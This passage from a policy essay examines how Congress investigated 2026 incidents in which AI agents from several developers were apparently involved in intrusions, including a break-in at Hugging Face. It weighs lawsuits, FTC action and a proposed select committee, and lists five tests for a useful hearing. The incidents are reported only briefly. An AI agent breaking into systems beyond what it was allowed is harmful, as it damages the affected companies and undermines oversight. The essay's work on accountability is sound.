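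The case may not get that far. OpenAI might argue that an advocacy group has no right to sue over a break-in at someone else's company. Hugging Face would be a more obvious plaintiff, but The Record noted that its chief executive said in July he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The two companies were also investigating the incident together. The public may learn little even from a successful suit, because judges often let companies keep documents confidential and a settlement can end the inquiry before trial.

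For the 2026 intrusions, the FTC and the California suit seem more likely than a hearing to force the disclosure of documents, and external evaluators are more likely to explain the agents' behaviour. Committees are better placed to connect these findings, publish them and propose a law, and nobody else in the table has that job.

### How to make a congressional inquiry work better

The Brennan Center brief by Toh, published the day before the September hearing, is right to emphasise systemic failures, because an inquiry into a single company can miss a cause that several share. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all used the same outside firm, Irregular, for security testing. Irregular told Reuters that a misconfigured environment caused the Anthropic and Meta incidents. House Democrats asked Anthropic why its testing partner had failed to notice the problem, but Irregular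 was not a witness at the September hearing, where it could have helped senators understand the failures at both Anthropic and Meta.

In *AI isn't just standing by. It's doing things — without guardrails* (2025), Representative Lieu proposed that Congress turn the House's AI task force into a select committee that could hold public hearings, put witnesses under oath and employ its own staff. The task force had agreed unanimously on more than 80 recommendations but had not discussed general-purpose AI agents because they barely existed then. A permanent staff could keep up with such changes better than a group that disbands after its report.

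A select committee on AI would mainly add staff and a single place to send AI incidents, since existing committees can already hold public hearings and swear in witnesses. It would probably need a standing committee to approve its bills, as the House select committee on China did when its leaders introduced the TikTok bill. Other committees might resent losing a prominent subject.

Public Citizen asked Congress in July to obtain all the relevant incident reports and technical findings as well as hold hearings. Together with the record of earlier inquiries, these proposals suggest five questions to ask about any hearing on an AI incident:

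- **Did the committee get documents first?** The Boeing investigators did, but Josh Hawley held his hearing before OpenAI's answers were due.
- **Did people who understand AI testing help to prepare it?** Outsiders often can't see who advised a committee, but the questions give a clue. Members with good advice ask which tests a company ran and what result would have stopped a launch.
- **Did someone responsible for the decisions testify under oath?** Nobody from a frontier developer did in September. The head of OpenAI's testing team might be more useful than Altman.
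- **Did the committee publish a report?** A report lets readers compare the committee's conclusions with the evidence. Hawley's subcommittee does not appear to have published one.
- **Did it set a date for follow-up?** A deadline for written answers counts only if the committee says publicly whether the company met it.

A hearing can fail one of these checks for a good reason. A committee that meets within days of a serious attack will have few documents, but it may be right to warn the public anyway, as long as it returns to the subject once it has more. Hawley has little time left to do that as chairman, because Democrats take control of the Senate in January. If his subcommittee publishes what it has collected before then, the next chair can start from that material instead of sending OpenAI another list of questions.
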